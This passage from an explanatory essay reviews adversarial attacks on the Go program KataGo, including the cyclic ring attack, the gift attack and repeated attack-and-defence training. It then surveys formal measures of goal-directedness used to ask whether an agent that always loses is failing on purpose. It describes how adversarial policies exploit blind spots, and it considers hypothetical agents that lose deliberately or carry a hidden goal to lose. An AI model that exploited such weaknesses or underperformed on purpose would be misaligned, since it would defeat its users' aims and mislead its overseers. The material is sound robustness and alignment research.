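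The passing attack shows more clearly that the adversary judged the positions better than KataGo did. In the sample of 250 games against that adversary, KataGo's network always estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5 per cent after its last move. On average it predicted a win by 134.5 points, but KataGo was one move away from losing by 86. The adversary's much smaller network estimated its own chance of winning at 98.6 per cent just before the end, and it won 98.8 per cent of the time, so a neural network could judge these positions accurately even though KataGo's did not.

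### What KataGo does with more search

KataGo lost less often to the cyclic adversary when it searched more. If it were using its skill to lose, more search should have helped it lose more reliably. But the drop in losses could have happened for reasons unrelated to KataGo's aims. When KataGo searches more, the adversary predicts its moves less accurately, and KataGo might also form fewer rings.

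A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits per move and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. The researchers then had KataGo search those positions with more visits. It ranked a winning move first in five of them with 50,000 visits and in eight with 500,000.

This is stronger evidence about KataGo's aim than its estimates are, because it depends on the moves KataGo chose when it had more ability. The sample was small and the expert chose the positions by hand, but the change was clearly towards winning. More search did not always prevent the mistake, however, and in five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion.

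The adversary also seems to have adapted to deeper search. KataGo's last chance to save the game came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture in 25 games it lost to an earlier version at low search, and 8.4 moves before the capture in 25 games it lost to the final version at ten million visits. Wang and colleagues suggest that the adversary learned to set traps that took more search to detect. KataGo may also have escaped the simpler traps at ten million visits, leaving only harder ones among its losses, but they think this explains little of the difference.

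### Beginners who beat the adversary

One of the researchers, a Go novice, won both his games against the cyclic adversary, by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and also beat the passing adversary twice. The researchers then let the public play the cyclic adversary on KGS, an online Go server, for a month. After more than 2,300 games, it had a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

These games complete the cycle that Wang and colleagues were looking for, in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats strong human players, and even weak human players beat the adversary. The researchers estimated KataGo's strength rather than testing it against professionals themselves. They used ratings and the record of ELF OpenGo, a weaker program that won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players. The adversary was at some disadvantage against people because its search modeled their play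 on KataGo's, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human play would have helped it much.

The cycle is good evidence that the adversary did not win by being better at Go, but much weaker evidence about KataGo's aims. A champion who deliberately lost every match to one friend would produce the same cycle. The friend would beat the champion, the champion would beat everyone else, and many of those players would beat the friend.

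The play of an early version of KataGo may help explain why weak players can do well against the adversary. As the adversary's training turned to capturing large groups, it began to win less often against this version. The early KataGo made many unnecessary defensive moves, which Wang and colleagues compare to the way human beginners play. Some of these moves happened to save the group, although the program showed no sign of detecting the trap.

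### The same attack against other programs

Wang and colleagues also tested the cyclic adversary against ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, two other superhuman programs it had not trained against. It won 5 of 142 games against ELF OpenGo (3.5 per cent) and 8 of 132 against Leela Zero (6.1 per cent). These win rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs. The adversary still chose its moves as if it were playing KataGo, so its predictions were often wrong.

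Kellin Pelrine, a human expert and one of the researchers, did much better with the same idea. He learned the cyclic attack from records of the adversary's games and then used it without help from a computer. To win, he had to capture the ring and also hold enough of the rest of the board.

Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot on KGS, the strongest bot available there at the time. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would be almost certain to beat anyone. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they searched 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used the attack against several programs, including ELF OpenGo and Tencent's FineArt.

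The adversary's low win rates therefore understate how widely the weakness is shared. Its exact moves were fitted to KataGo, but the idea behind them also works against programs built by other teams. This makes deliberate losing harder to believe, because several programs trained to win would all have had to acquire the goal of losing and act on it in the same unusual positions. A blind spot that similar training methods tend to produce is a much simpler explanation.

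### How the network responds to a ring

To find where the misjudgement arises, Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity on pairs of nearly identical positions. One position in each pair contained a complete ring, and in the other they had changed or moved a stone or two to break it. They chose changes that barely affected the score, the best moves or which groups could survive, but many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently.

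The clearest difference was in layer 26 of the network, where each of the 256 channels holds one number for every point on the board. Two or three channels differed across the whole board depending on whether the ring was complete. These channels no longer stood out when the researchers made a similar change to a position where the ring was already broken. The same channels also changed in a later version of KataGo that had trained on ring positions.

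David Wu, who created KataGo, has suggested an explanation. To judge whether a group is safe, the network has to work out how many empty points lie next to it, and it may do this by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring, the information could return to where it began, so the network would count the same empty points repeatedly and conclude that the group was very safe.

The activation study is consistent with this idea but does not test it directly, because the researchers did not alter the channels to see whether KataGo's play improved. Some measures of activity began to differ around layer 21, so layer 26 may only show the effect of an earlier error. The study is good evidence that the ring itself affects KataGo's judgement, but it doesn't show why, since a network secretly trained to lose whenever a ring appeared might also have channels that respond to rings.

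### Whether an attack that people can learn shows only a weak victim

KataGo misjudges rings, and would do so even if nobody exploited the mistake. This partly supports the objection that an attack simple enough for a person to learn shows only that KataGo is weak, and that calling its opponent an adversary gives that opponent too much credit.

But using a strategy can take much less skill than finding it, as when a child beats a predictable agent by reading moves from a card. Here, the adversary found the strategy during training, and Pelrine learned it from the adversary's games. He still needed to be good at Go, but nowhere near as good as KataGo normally is.

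The history of KataGo supports this reply. Many enthusiasts and professionals had practiced against it and used it for analysis since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before their attacks. They learned of the problem with rings only when their adversary found it. Once they published the attack, other players could copy it.

### Training on positions from the attack

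Wu tried to remove the weakness by training KataGo on examples of it. From December 2022, 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games started from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against a retrained version that used 1,600 visits per move.

Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against retrained versions of KataGo. This took 1,155 V100 days, about half the computing used for the original attack. The adversary then won 47 per cent of games against the May 2023 version at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings. As it adapted to the new version, its win rate against the older KataGo fell from 97 to 56 per cent.

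Tseng and colleagues repeated the test on a version from December 2023, which had trained on such positions for a year and never lost to the original adversary. They trained two new adversaries against it, one that used another cyclic attack and one that used a "gift attack" that did not involve a ring.

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. To recover, KataGo would need to capture a stone back, but a rule against repeating board positions forbids the move. A group of the adversary's stones that had seemed lost then survives, and KataGo's position collapses.

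KataGo's losses to the gift attack look more like self-sabotage than its other defeats do, because the network's input marks moves that the repetition rule forbids, and the sacrifice would not have helped KataGo even without the rule. But this attack, too, worked less well when KataGo searched more, which would be odd if KataGo were giving the stones away in order to lose.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the gift adversary's win rate had fallen from 91 per cent to zero at 512 visits, and the cyclic adversary's from 65 per cent to 3 per cent at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic adversary, which built larger, longer rings and won most of its games against the May version. They spent 293 V100 GPU-days adapting it from the adversary that had beaten KataGo a year earlier.

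### Repeated rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues next tried to exhaust the possible attacks by training defender and attacker in turn. They ran nine rounds, starting with the KataGo version and the cyclic adversary from Wang and colleagues' experiments. In each round, a copy of KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Once KataGo's results stopped improving, they froze it and trained the adversary against it.

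With at least a modest amount of search, the final defender lost only a few per cent of games to the adversaries it had trained against. The ninth adversary, which it had not trained against, won 42 per cent of games even when the defender used 65,536 visits per move. All nine adversaries used rings. To a person, the differences between their attacks are small and barely affect how hard they are to stop.

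Another adversary, trained separately against the final defender, won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. The ninth adversary beat the same defender in 59 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, so the other adversary's low win rate there did not mean that more search made the defender safe.

The defence also made KataGo somewhat worse at ordinary Go. The version from before the nine rounds won 66 per cent of games against the final defender when both used 4,096 visits. Finding new attacks used far more computing than any other part of the process, about 18 times as much as training the defender.

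### A different kind of network

KataGo, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero all use convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from neighbouring points. To test whether this design caused the weakness, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that it reached the level of the best human players at 32,768 visits per move, and it won two of its three games against professionals.

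The original adversary had never trained against the transformer but still won 2.5 per cent of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78 per cent at 65,536 visits, again with rings. This shows that the weakness is not limited to convolutional networks. It does not show that such attacks take little compute, because the adversary had used more than four times as much in total as the transformer. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, because an opponent with the same blind spot would rarely exploit it.

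The table gives their main results for the three defences.

| Defended program | Adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New cyclic attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Newer cyclic attack | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Newer cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
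| After nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 4,096 | 59% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Original cyclic adversary | 512 | 2.5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic adversary | 65,536 | 78% |

### Why defences stopped old adversaries but not new ones

The retrained versions of KataGo won nearly all their games against adversaries that had previously beaten it. If KataGo had wanted to lose to such opponents, it no longer did. This isn't decisive, because the retraining rewarded KataGo for winning from the positions those adversaries created, and could have removed a wish to lose as well as a blind spot. But heavy losses returned only after someone trained an adversary against the new version. A program that still wanted to lose could have lost to the old adversaries.

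The new attacks also show that KataGo learned little from each correction. It learned to handle the rings it had trained on but still misjudged others, whereas a person who understands why a ring is in danger can recognize the danger in a ring of any shape. The gift attack suggests that KataGo has unrelated weaknesses too, so even a complete understanding of rings would not make it safe.

A defence that stops an old adversary has therefore passed only an easy test. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reports a similar problem with reinforcement-learning agents outside Go. The researchers tested six defences against 432 attackers that used the same method with different training settings. The attackers that were strongest against one defence were mostly not the strongest against another, so the researchers recommend tuning attackers to each defence.

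These results don't prove that a robust Go program is impossible. Most of the defences made successful attacks harder, and Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a known attack was much easier than finding a new one. They think training against a large enough collection of attacks might work. The newest KataGo network they tested dates from May 2024, and they did not test the larger networks that KataGo began releasing that month.

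## Measuring goal-directedness in an agent that always fails

The evidence that KataGo was trying to win includes its training, its estimates of its own chances and its better play with more search. Some researchers have looked for a more general method, a formula that uses an agent's behaviour to calculate how strongly it pursues a given goal. They call this goal-directedness. An agent is goal-directed towards winning to the degree that assuming it wants to win helps predict what it does.

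An agent that always fails is a hard case for this approach, because we can predict its results perfectly by supposing that it wants to lose, even if an adversary causes every loss.

### The intentional stance

The link between goals and prediction comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. An observer who takes what he calls the physical stance predicts a thing's behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. An observer who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent and works out what it would do given its beliefs and desires. Dennett holds that we are justified in attributing goals to a thing when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

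*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of his examples. Someone who thinks a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, so physics gives the easier prediction. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "it switches on the heating when the room is too cold" and "it wants the room to stay near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. The network that proposes moves for the Go program AlphaGo is easier to describe by its goal, because a mechanical description would be a huge list of numbers, while saying that it wants to win at Go takes only a few words.

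The alternating agent in the coin-matching game resembles the thermostat. You could predict its next coin by supposing that it wants to lose, but only if you also knew what its opponent was about to show. You can make the same prediction without that information if you know that the agent alternates.

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turn the choice of stance into a calculation with Bayes' rule. They describe a device by a rule that maps what it observes to what it does. They describe an agent by a goal and an error rate, which is how often it fails to take the best action for that goal. The method starts with equal odds on the two kinds of description, so

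P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Each probability on the right is an average over many possible goals or rules.

They tested this on a triangle moving around a small grid with four coloured balloons. An agent would head for one of the balloons, while a device would react only to its last move and the square in front of it. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the method favoured "agent" by about 940 to 1. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the method favoured "device" by more than 200 million to 1. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent, because few reactive rules would have got it there.

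The method treats every error rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which matters for an agent that always fails. Suppose an agent makes T choices between two actions and takes the better one k times. The probability of its behaviour, given the goal, is then

1 / [(T + 1) × C(T, k)]

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the T occasions. There is exactly one way to be right every time and one way to be wrong every time. Over 100 choices, both records have a probability of 1/101, whereas any particular record with 50 right choices has a probability of about 10^-31. Perfect failure is therefore as good a sign of agency as perfect success. But the formula attributes it to an agent that wants to win and errs on every move, and an agent that wants to lose and never errs would fit equally well.

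### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces a graded measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), based on the same idea. It starts with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number according to the supposed goal. For every average utility that an agent could achieve, one finds the policy that achieves it with maximum entropy, meaning that the policy is as random as possible in all other respects. These model policies range from the worst possible performance to the best, and they assume nothing about the agent beyond how well it does.

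The score compares the agent's behaviour with the model policy that predicts it best:

MEG = maximum over model policies m of the average, under the agent's policy, of [log m(action) - log(1/n)]

Here n is the number of options, and the terms for multiple decisions are added together. The first logarithm is high when the model gives a high probability to what the agent does. The second is the score of a blind guess. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat (about 1.44 bits).

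For a single decision, the model policies have the form

m(d) = exp(β U(d)) / sum over all options d' of exp(β U(d'))

U(d) is the expected utility of option d, and β sets how strongly the policy favours options with higher expected utility. The policy chooses at random when β = 0, nearly always chooses the best option when β is large and positive, and nearly always chooses the worst when β is large and negative.

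MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that sees cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The utility is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and -1 if it doesn't. The model policy that fits best also goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, which requires β = ln 2. Its average log-probability is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = -0.50

A blind guess scores ln 0.5 = -0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19 nats. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best model predicts this with certainty and scores ln 1 = 0, so its MEG is 0.69 nats.

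Now suppose the mouse goes away from the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best-fitting model has β = -ln 2, the two terms in the sum swap, and the MEG is again 0.19.

| How often the mouse gets the cheese | Best-fitting β | MEG | Signed MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | plus infinity | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | -0.69 | 0.19 | -0.19 |
| 0% | minus infinity | 0.69 | -0.69 |

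MacDermott and colleagues say this symmetry fits the intuition that MEG measures how unlikely a result is to be an accident. They also offer the signed variant in the last column, which is negative if the policy does worse than random choice, but they use the unsigned version in the paper for simplicity.

The unsigned scores match the information in a respondent's test answers. At 20 or 80 per cent accuracy, each answer carries 0.28 bits, which equals 0.19 nats. With more than two options, MEG scores consistent failure much lower than consistent success. It gives little weight to failures that almost anyone would produce, so someone who never guesses a safe's six-digit code scores about a millionth of a nat.

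MacDermott and colleagues found the corresponding effect for success, where hitting a bigger target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. When they enlarged the target from one square to three in a small grid with a cliff, the MEG of optimal policies fell from 37.8 to 16.8.

### Two models of the same 100 losses

To compute MEG, an observer needs a model of the environment that gives the utility of each action. In the coin-matching game, the agent wins a round when the two coins differ. In this example, a win has utility 1, a loss has utility 0, and the agent has lost all 100 rounds.

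One model treats the opponent's coins as a fixed sequence, which would have been the same whatever the agent did. In each round, one side of the coin wins and the other loses, and the agent always shows the losing side. A model policy shows the losing side with probability

1 / (1 + e^β)

which approaches 1 as β falls towards minus infinity. The best-fitting model therefore predicts every coin, and

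MEG = 100 × (ln 1 - ln 1/2) = 100 ln 2 ≈ 69.3 nats

This is ln 2 per round, the highest score possible with two options. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a policy reaches the maximum if it is uniquely best or uniquely worst, and the agent's policy here is uniquely worst. Its signed score is -69.3.

The other model treats the opponent as replying to the agent, by showing whatever the agent shows. Every policy then loses every round, so the only attainable utility is zero. The most random policy that attains it tosses a fair coin each time. This is the only model policy, and it gives each of the agent's coins a probability of one half:

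MEG = 100 × (ln 1/2 - ln 1/2) = 0

MacDermott and colleagues use the same step to prove that a system has no goal-directedness towards a utility it cannot affect.

The two models agree about every coin that either player showed and differ only about what the opponent would have shown if the agent had chosen differently. So the score can be anything from the maximum to zero, depending on an assumption that the 100 rounds cannot test. The method of Orseau and colleagues has the same problem. Suppose its devices choose each coin according to the last one, as the alternating agent does. The method then gives a 98 per cent probability that the player is an agent if the opponent is modelled as a fixed sequence, but a probability of almost 1 that the player is a device if the opponent is modelled as replying to the player.

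The right model depends on the opponent. The fixed sequence is accurate if the opponent alternates out of habit. The replying opponent is an idealization, since no real opponent could match a hidden coin toss, but it describes well an opponent that can work out any rule the agent might follow.

Choosing a model is harder when a child reads the winning moves from a card. During play, the child's coins are a fixed sequence, so the agent gets the maximum score for avoiding wins. But whoever wrote the card would have written a different one for an agent with a different rule. The replying model is therefore correct only if it includes the writing of the card. An observer who models only the match will attribute to the agent a pattern that the card's writer created.

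The fixed-sequence model also doesn't account for what the agent knows. The model policy with a very negative β picks the losing coin every time because its formula contains the opponent's next coin. A deliberate loser would need that information too, but the alternating agent doesn't have it.

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG describes behaviour only in the situations where it is measured, so nearly identical policies can receive very different scores if they lead to different situations. In the coin game, suppose that half the rounds are against the adversary and half are against someone who tosses a coin, with both players' coins treated as fixed sequences. The agent then loses 75 per cent of rounds, and its MEG falls from 0.69 to 0.13 nats per round. If only a tenth of the rounds are against the adversary, its MEG is 0.005. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that studying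 how a system behaves when its environment is deliberately changed might separate its true goals from goals that merely happen to fit its behaviour.

The choice of outcomes also matters, because any deterministic policy can get the maximum score for a goal that concerns only its own actions. The alternating agent, for example, is perfectly goal-directed towards showing alternate sides, whatever the opponent does.

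*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes a measure that doesn't require a particular goal. It compares the probabilities of getting a policy in two ways, for example by finding a near-optimal policy for a random reward function and by picking a policy at random. A high ratio of the first probability to the second suggests that the policy pursues something. But if the sampling is as likely to pick a reward for losing as a reward for winning, skilled losing and skilled winning will look equally goal-directed.

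### Optimization in bits

One might hope to find the source of a failure by measuring optimization instead of goals. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts with an outcome and an order of preference over all the outcomes that were possible. His measure is

bits = log2(number of possible outcomes / number ranked at least as high as the actual one)

Hitting a target that makes up a millionth of the possibilities takes about 20 bits.

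A series of 100 rounds has 2^100 possible records of wins and losses, and only one consists entirely of losses. The measure gives that record 100 bits under a preference for the agent losing, because no other record is as good, and log2(1) = 0 bits under a preference for the agent winning, because every record is at least as good. Something pushed the outcome strongly towards losses, but the calculation is the same whether the agent or its opponent wanted them. The 100 bits equal 69.3 nats, which is also the value MEG gives for a fixed sequence.

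A later summary of the post describes the measure as how improbable the goal would be without the optimizing process. This suggests trying to locate the source by replacing each player in turn with coin tosses. If the opponent copies the agent, replacing the agent changes nothing, while replacing the opponent makes 100 losses almost impossible, so the test attributes all 100 bits to the opponent. But if the child is reading from a card, replacing either player reduces the probability of 100 losses to 2^-100, so the test attributes the full 100 bits to each player and does not separate them.

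Daniel Filan has raised a similar objection. A person without a working liver would be very unlikely to make money, yet it seems absurd to conclude that her liver is an optimizer working to make money, because a part can be necessary for an outcome without steering towards it.

### Optimizing systems without an optimizer

Filan's example appears in Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020). Flint argues that there is often no answer to the question of which part of a system does the optimizing. He defines an optimizing system as a whole physical system that tends to move from a wide range of starting points to a small set of target states, and keeps doing so when disturbed. A ball in a valley is a simple case because it rolls to the bottom even if nudged. Billiard balls are not an optimizing system because moving one changes where they all come to rest.

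Flint contrasts his definition, which depends mainly on recovery from disturbance, with Yudkowsky's, which depends on how improbable the outcome is. Suppose the target in the coin game is matching coins, and the alternating agent slips once by showing heads twice in a row. An opponent still studying the agent will soon get back in step and the agent will start losing again, but if the opponent is reading from a card, the two will stay out of step and the agent will win every remaining round. A perfect record produced by a card therefore scores 100 bits by Yudkowsky's definition, although the two players do not form an optimizing system in Flint's sense during the match.

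Flint allows that some systems divide fairly clearly into a part that optimizes and a part that it acts on. A robot moving a vase can recover if the vase's position changes, but a tiny change to the robot's memory might stop it or give it a new target. By this standard, the opponent that gets back in step is the optimizing part of the coin game. Reversing its aim would make the agent win every round, whereas the alternating agent has no setting that could be reversed to make it win. If the agent were instead losing deliberately to an opponent who alternates out of habit, the agent would be the part that corrects a slip.

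But Flint's definition does not guarantee such a division. A tree grows to its full size despite losing branches, and he argues that no part of it is the optimizer. Natural selection produced the tree, but the system he analyses contains only the tree and its surroundings as it grows. Likewise, an analysis of the match alone would exclude the writing of the card or the training of an adversary.

In a review posted under the essay, a critic objects that the definition omits learning. The critic holds that an agent can steer many environments towards a goal without knowing beforehand which one it is in. KataGo's cyclic adversary rarely beats programs it did not train against, so on this view much of the agency would lie in the adversary's training process and less in the finished player.

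According to *Defining optimization*, a page on a research group's wiki, no formal definition of an optimizing system is generally accepted yet. Its companion page, *Order-theoretic optimization*, also allows for systems that optimize without containing an optimizer.

### Reversed planners and changed opponents

The symmetry in MEG has a deeper source, which Armstrong and Mindermann describe with their planners and reward functions. They define the reverse of a planner p by -p(R) = p(-R), so the two reversals cancel:

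-p(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R)

An agent that competently tries to lose has the same policy as one that wants to win but always does the opposite of what would help it win. MEG can't distinguish their goals, because multiplying a utility function by any nonzero number, including -1, leaves the score unchanged. The signed variant gives both agents a negative score.

Simplicity does not decide between the two, even when it is measured by a description's running time as well as its length. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that some of the simplest explanations attribute no real goal. One combines a reward of zero for everything with the planner that ignores its reward. They regard this as a degenerate account of a person, but it is close to the truth for an agent that alternates regardless of what happens.

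The agent has a different policy under the adversary explanation than under the other two. The table shows how many rounds out of 100 each explanation predicts the agent will lose against each of three opponents.

| Explanation | Opponent alternates in step | Opponent always shows heads | Opponent tosses a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited agent that alternates | 100 | 50 | about 50 |
| Wants to lose and plans well | 100 | nearly 100 | about 50 |
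| Wants to win and plans in reverse | 100 | nearly 100 | about 50 |

Changing the opponent can therefore distinguish an exploited agent from the other two, depending on the new opponent. Coin tosses don't work because every policy loses about half the rounds against them. No opponent can distinguish between the last two rows, because they describe the same policy.

A result that fits the first row would remove the reason to think the agent's goal is to lose, but it would not prove that its goal is to win.

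Partial reversals happen in practice. A patient who confuses the two response keys on a memory test plans in reverse throughout the test, and a programmer who flips the sign of a reward creates a model that competently pursues the wrong goal. An examiner can discover the patient's mistake because it affects only her use of the keys, and she can still say which number she remembers. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof concerns reversals that cover everything an agent does, which would include what the patient says.

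In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a full house instead of folding. She may want to win Bob's money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win hers. These goals are exact opposites in this hand, but either could lead her to call. She might expect to win because of her cards and call for the money, or expect to lose because Bob has been playing confidently and call to flatter him.

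Reading the procedure in Alice's head would help decide between these explanations. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while in the other she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half. But an observer could use this only if they knew what the parts of the procedure stood for. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that, in practice, we could watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's hand, but they reply that we would still rely on many assumptions about how people pursue their goals.

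### Adding assumptions about rationality

Researchers who infer goals from behaviour usually make such assumptions explicitly. A common one is noisy rationality, the assumption that an agent makes mistakes but chooses better actions more often than worse ones. In MEG, this assumption rules out negative values of β, and therefore the agent that plans in reverse.

This assumption is too strong for people, whose mistakes follow patterns, and it can also mislead an observer about an exploited agent. If the observer treats the opponent's coins as a fixed sequence that the agent knows, a noisily rational agent that wanted to win would lose each round with probability at most one half, and all 100 rounds with probability at most 8 x 10^-31. An agent that wanted to lose could lose all 100 almost certainly. The observer would therefore conclude that the alternating agent wanted to lose, whatever its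 actual goal.

The observer can avoid this mistake by also considering what the agent knew. If the agent cannot foresee which side of the coin its opponent will show, heads and tails may look equally good to it, and showing the losing side is then no evidence about its goal. An assumption about rationality therefore has to cover an agent's beliefs as well as its choices.

Other approaches try to learn the pattern of an agent's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who infer a person's preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning. Another method starts with a planner close to noisy rationality and adjusts it to fit systematic errors. Armstrong and Mindermann think this second method is promising because it assumes more than simplicity but less than noisy rationality.

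Another way to measure goal-directedness is to assume that an agent acts sensibly in the kind of environment that shaped it, within the limits of its computing power. This probably would not work for people, since it is extremely difficult in practice and would treat human goals as roughly the same as evolution's. It is easier to apply to KataGo, whose training environment is known. In self-play, KataGo's moves make sense as attempts to win, and its failures against the cyclic adversary occur in positions that are rarely exploited in self-play.

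Armstrong and Mindermann's account of manipulation fits this reading. They say someone overrides a person's reward function by putting her in a situation where her usual policy does badly by that reward. An adversary does this to KataGo by leading it into a position with a ring. However, their framework also permits a "twisted" reward, under which the person wants one thing in ordinary situations and the opposite in manipulated ones. A KataGo that wanted to win except when a ring was in danger would make the same moves. Armstrong and Mindermann consider twisted rewards very unlikely because the idea conflicts with intuition, not because any observation rules it out.

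## Counterfactual tests for locating the cause of a failure

No measure of goal-directedness can locate the cause of a failure from a single record of losses, because the cause depends on what would have happened under different conditions. A counterfactual test changes one part of the situation and checks whether the failure persists. In the coin-matching game, for example, an observer can replace the opponent with one that always shows heads. The observer can also change what each player knows or what counts as a win, but first needs some account of which changes an agent ought to respond to.

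### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not grow if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

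The rock example is also an objection to the method of Orseau and colleagues, which uses only a system's behaviour and so could attribute a goal to a system whose behaviour fits one by chance. Kenton and colleagues add that their own test works even for a single choice between two options, where the behaviour is too simple for attributing a goal to shorten its description.

Their definition is narrower than "a system that selects actions". If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the existing thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, so the thermostat is not an agent by this definition. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together do count as one. Similarly, reinforcement learning would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the policy generally will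 not adapt once frozen.

### The mouse on the ice

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the definition with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can choose to go left or right, but there is ice on the ground. It reaches the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

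pq + (1 - p)(1 - q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

The second term covers the cases where the mouse slips to the left and the cheese is there. Choosing left gives a 0.3 chance of getting the cheese, so a mouse that wants the cheese goes right.

If q falls to 0.1, the two chances swap and the mouse should go left. The same happens if p falls to 0.25, so that the mouse slips more often than not. If both change, the mouse should go right again.

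Kenton and colleagues call p and q mechanism variables. The ordinary variables are the mouse's choice, its final position and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism variable that sets how it depends on its causes. The mechanism behind the choice is the mouse's policy, and the mouse counts as an agent because this policy responds to p and q.

The mouse can respond to a change only if it knows about it in time. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) distinguishes changes made before an agent chooses its policy from changes made afterwards. Suppose the mouse plays many rounds. An experimenter who moves the cheese in all of them and lets the mouse learn the new location is making a pre-policy change. Moving the cheese in one round without warning is a post-policy change, so the mouse behaves as before.

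A capable agent can seem to be failing on purpose when something changes after it has settled on a policy. If the cheese moves to the left after the mouse has settled on going right, the mouse gets it only 30 per cent of the time, although guessing would give 50. An observer who arrived after the move might think the mouse disliked cheese. Once the mouse learns of the move, it will switch to the left if it wants cheese and keep going right if it dislikes it.

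Kenton and colleagues also test whether an agent wants a result for its own sake or as a means to something else. The mouse cares about its position only as a way of getting cheese. If the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, and the mouse knows this, the mouse has no reason to respond to changes in the ice.

The same method could test whether a player is losing deliberately because someone pays her for each loss. The experimenter pays her the same amount whatever the result, tells her so, and then changes what she has to do to lose. If she no longer adapts to keep losing, she was losing for the money.

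### An adversary and its frozen victim

When someone trains an adversary against a frozen victim, each player's policy produces its moves, and the victim's policy shapes the adversary's. Changing the victim and training the adversary again produces a different adversary, as happened when new adversaries found different ways to beat the retrained runners and Go programs. The adversary has no such influence on the victim's policy, because the victim no longer learns.

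The adversary adapts to the victim only during training. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2022) gives the example of a victim that always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors. The adversary soon learns to play paper every time. If the victim then switches to scissors, the trained adversary loses every game.

The influence runs one way partly because the researchers froze the victim. If they froze the adversary and retrained the victim, it would run the other way. To explain a particular record, an observer therefore has to find out which policy responded to the other before or during the recorded games. When an agent loses deliberately, the influence runs from the opponent to the agent, because the agent adjusts its play to whatever will make it lose.

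### Five tests in the coin-matching game

Suppose an agent has lost 100 rounds to an opponent whose coins alternated in step with its own. Either the agent has a frozen policy of alternating and the opponent studied it beforehand, or the opponent alternates out of habit and the agent is matching it to lose. Assume that an agent that loses on purpose can predict any opponent that follows a simple pattern, if it can find out the pattern.

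An observer could replace the opponent, deny the opponent access to the agent, hide the opponent from the agent, give the agent private randomness, or reverse the payoff and let the agent learn of it. The table shows how many rounds out of 100 the agent would lose under each explanation. Some tests appear in more than one version because their details can change the predicted result.

| Change | Exploited agent that alternates | Deliberate loser |
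|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| New opponent tosses a fair coin | about 50 | about 50 |
| New opponent always shows heads | 50 | 100 |
| Opponent cannot observe the agent during the match | 100 | 100 |
| Opponent has never had any information about the agent | about 50 | 100 |
| Agent has no information about the opponent | 100 | about 50 |
| Agent must follow a hidden coin toss | about 50 | about 50 |
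| Agent may use a hidden coin toss if it wishes | 100 | 100 |
| Matching coins now win for the agent, but neither player knows | 0 | 0 |
| Matching coins now win for the agent, and only the agent knows | 0 | 100 |

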